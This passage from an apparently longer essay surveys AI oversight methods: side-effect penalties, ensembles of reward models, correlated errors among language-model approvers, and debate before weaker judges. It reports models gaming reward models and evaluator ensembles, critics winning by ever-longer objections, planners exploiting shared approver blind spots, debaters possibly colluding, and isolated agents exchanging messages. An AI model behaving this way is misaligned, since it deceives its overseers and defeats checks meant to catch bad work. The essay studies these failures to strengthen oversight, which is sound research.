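where *R* is the reward for its task, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals and *λ* sets how much side effects count. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then devoted itself to that goal. The agent never actually pursues the auxiliary goals. It pays for changing its ability to pursue them.

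Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 by pushing a crate into a corner, but can't get the crate back out. If it does nothing, it could achieve 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another. If it pushes the crate, it could achieve 4 and 6. The average change is 3, so with *λ* at 0.5 the penalty is 1.5, which is more than the reward, and the agent leaves the crate alone. As with Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, a large enough reward would outweigh this penalty.

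This penalty also applies to improvements. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues for this because penalizing gains as well as losses helps to remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only losses compared with inaction, which is closer to an approver's test.

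*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game for measuring side effects, played on a grid where cells live or die depending on their neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones. It can also destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its reward. Researchers measure the damage by comparing where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

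In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used this game to test the penalty with a single, almost arbitrary auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress each screen into one number, and made that number the auxiliary goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

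| Task | Side effects, as a share of the other agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are surprising given Farkas' lemma, which implies that a panel offers no protection for features its members don't care about. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so one goal can stand in for the rest. Armstrong had the same hope when he argued that getting rid of humans would affect almost any goal. But this depends on the environment, and a cleverer planner might find a way to do damage without affecting the chosen goal. Earlier experiments in much smaller environments led Turner and colleagues to expect that using four or eight auxiliary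 goals would improve the results, but it didn't.

The experiments also included a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In two of the three tasks without random new cells, it prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation did. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward, because cells kept changing regardless of what it did. To avoid this problem, a penalty has to compare the world with what would have happened without the agent's actions.

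The agent became more cautious when the researchers raised *λ* from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving, which is the penalty's equivalent of a deadlock. Because the penalty works only by shaping what the agent learns, the agent can do serious damage while it is still learning. A veto, by contrast, can stop a harmful action the first time anyone proposes it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an agent that first vetoes any action that would harm another party unacceptably, then pursues its own objective among the actions that remain. The paper also points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options and not those of other people, so a plan that locks villagers out of their homes might incur no penalty.

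A penalty can work like a veto if it outweighs any reward the agent could get. If the largest available reward is 100 and designers want to rule out any loss of 2 or more, the penalty per unit of loss must exceed 50. But if the penalty also applies to gains, a weight that high rules out any action that improves the agent's options by 2, which most useful work would probably do.

### Taking the lowest score

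Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. If they train a language model hard enough against the reward model's scores, it learns to give answers that score well without being good. This is called *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. One defence, similar to Taylor's maximin rule, is to score each answer with several reward models and count only the lowest score.

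Thomas Coste and colleagues tested cautious scoring by an ensemble of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A much larger reward model stood in for human judges, so that the researchers could check the answers' true quality. When a language model wrote many answers and the ensemble chose one, cautious scoring practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. It also reduced overoptimisation when the researchers trained the language model on the ensemble's scores.

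Taking the lowest score works if at least one judge notices the flaw. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't show whether this condition holds. If five judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all five may have overrated it. People need outside evidence of quality to tell which.

Searching through more candidates makes shared errors more damaging. Suppose the developer averages the scores of five judges, each with an error variance of 1. The variance of the average error, *v*, is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 0.6 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that picks the highest-scoring of *K* candidates. Under standard assumptions about the errors, and ignoring any bias that affects all candidates equally, the winner's score exceeds its true quality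 on average by at most

√(2*v* log *K*).

This limit is 1.66 for independent judges and 1,000 candidates. The correlated judges reach the same limit with 10 candidates. Approvers' errors therefore need to be much less correlated when a planner searches widely than when it considers a few plans.

In a small test, Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining scores from five judges. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the combined scores were used to pick one answer per problem. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge led to a correct pick for 10.8 per cent of the problems, and ranking them by average score did so for 10 per cent, a difference well within chance. Using the best single judge led to a correct pick for 7.5 per cent. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, so every method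 missed most of the problems it could have got right.

With longer training, a model can also learn to exploit an ensemble of evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators. Its accuracy at school mathematics rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Unanimous approval would be harder to obtain than a high combined score, since any one evaluator could block a faulty answer. But at least one evaluator would have to recognise the fault, which is less likely the more their mistakes overlap.

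### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Suppose each approver misses 5 per cent of bad plans. Two approvers both miss only 0.25 per cent if their mistakes are independent. If they make the same mistakes, the second approver catches nothing that the first missed, and the figure stays at 5 per cent. The table includes a case in between, in which every approver misses the same one bad plan in 100 and their other mistakes are independent. The last column applies if each approver also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good plans, independently of the others.

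| Approvers | Bad plans that pass: independent mistakes | Bad plans that pass: 1 in 100 fools everyone | Bad plans that pass: identical mistakes | Good plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 5% | 77% |
| 20 | almost none | 1.0% | 5% | 36% |

In the middle case, increasing the number of approvers from five to 20 blocks many more good plans and hardly any more bad ones. The figures are also based on the assumption that bad plans arrive at random. A planner that searches for whatever will pass may find the one bad plan in 100 that gets approved far more often than it would by chance.

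Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced a direct connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so replacing approvers with more accurate ones may make them less independent of each other.

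Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

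*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this figure above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

Kohli was interested in majority voting, but the counts also show what a unanimity rule would have done.

| Rule | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | No decision |
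|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 720 | 280 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 290 | 29 | 681 |

Requiring unanimity prevented about nine-tenths of the errors, but also three-fifths of the correct decisions. About one unanimous verdict in 11 was still wrong. Kohli calculated that the rate would have been about one in 10,000 if the mistakes had been independent. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human readers often disagreed too.

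A veto can block wrong answers that a majority vote would accept. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and if each model had a veto, one dissenter would be enough to block a wrong answer. Any one model could also block a right answer.

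A veto's effectiveness therefore depends most on how often every approver fails at once. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models can't determine this rate. For example, three models could each fail on two of four equally common kinds of question, with all three failing on one kind and a different model failing alone on each of the others. Any two models would then fail together 25 per cent of the time, just as they would if their failures were independent. But all three would also fail together 25 per cent of the time, rather than the 12.5 per cent expected under independence. Swapping all successes and failures would leave the pairwise correlations unchanged, but the three models would never all fail together.

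Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of 2.3 per cent. When Chen put graduate-level science questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent. Plans are open-ended too, but judging someone else's plan may be easier than solving a problem from scratch.

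Forecasting is closer to an approver's job, since approvers have to predict what a plan will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

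These studies didn't give the models opposed objectives. Opposed objectives wouldn't by themselves correct a false belief that the approvers share, but approvers would be less likely to share one if they got their evidence from different sources.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In AI *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Neither debater has a veto, so experiments on debate give only indirect evidence about the scheme. But they test whether opposed advocates bring out information that a less capable decision-maker can use, as the models of biased experts predict.

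Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer didn't help.

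Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though this drop may be due to chance. Weighted voting worked best for groups of human judges, raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain.

Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss a case together. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in a mistaken minority. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern. Approvers that pool their evidence before voting could therefore talk one of their members out of a well-founded veto, especially if they all run on the same model. Designers could record each approver's first judgment and ask it to give a specific reason for any change.

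A critic that comments on someone else's proposal resembles an approver more closely than a debater with an assigned side does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming and logic problems while another agreed or disagreed with its answer. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. A safety check benefits more from accepting fewer wrong answers than from accepting more right ones.

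The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and when the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In Krishna and Morgan's model, full disclosure depended on rebuttals, but in these problems the judge could check the first objection directly.

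Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems and also played the critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right. The solver's reward, *r*, was the share of eight judgments in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so their objectives were exactly opposed.

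Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. When the researchers weakened the judge further, adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for the weaker judge.

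In early runs, however, the critic persuaded the judge with longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. An approver that always gains from a refusal could cause the same problem on a panel where others weigh its arguments.

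All these experiments depend on the opponents actually opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that more advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Keeping opponents apart may be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.
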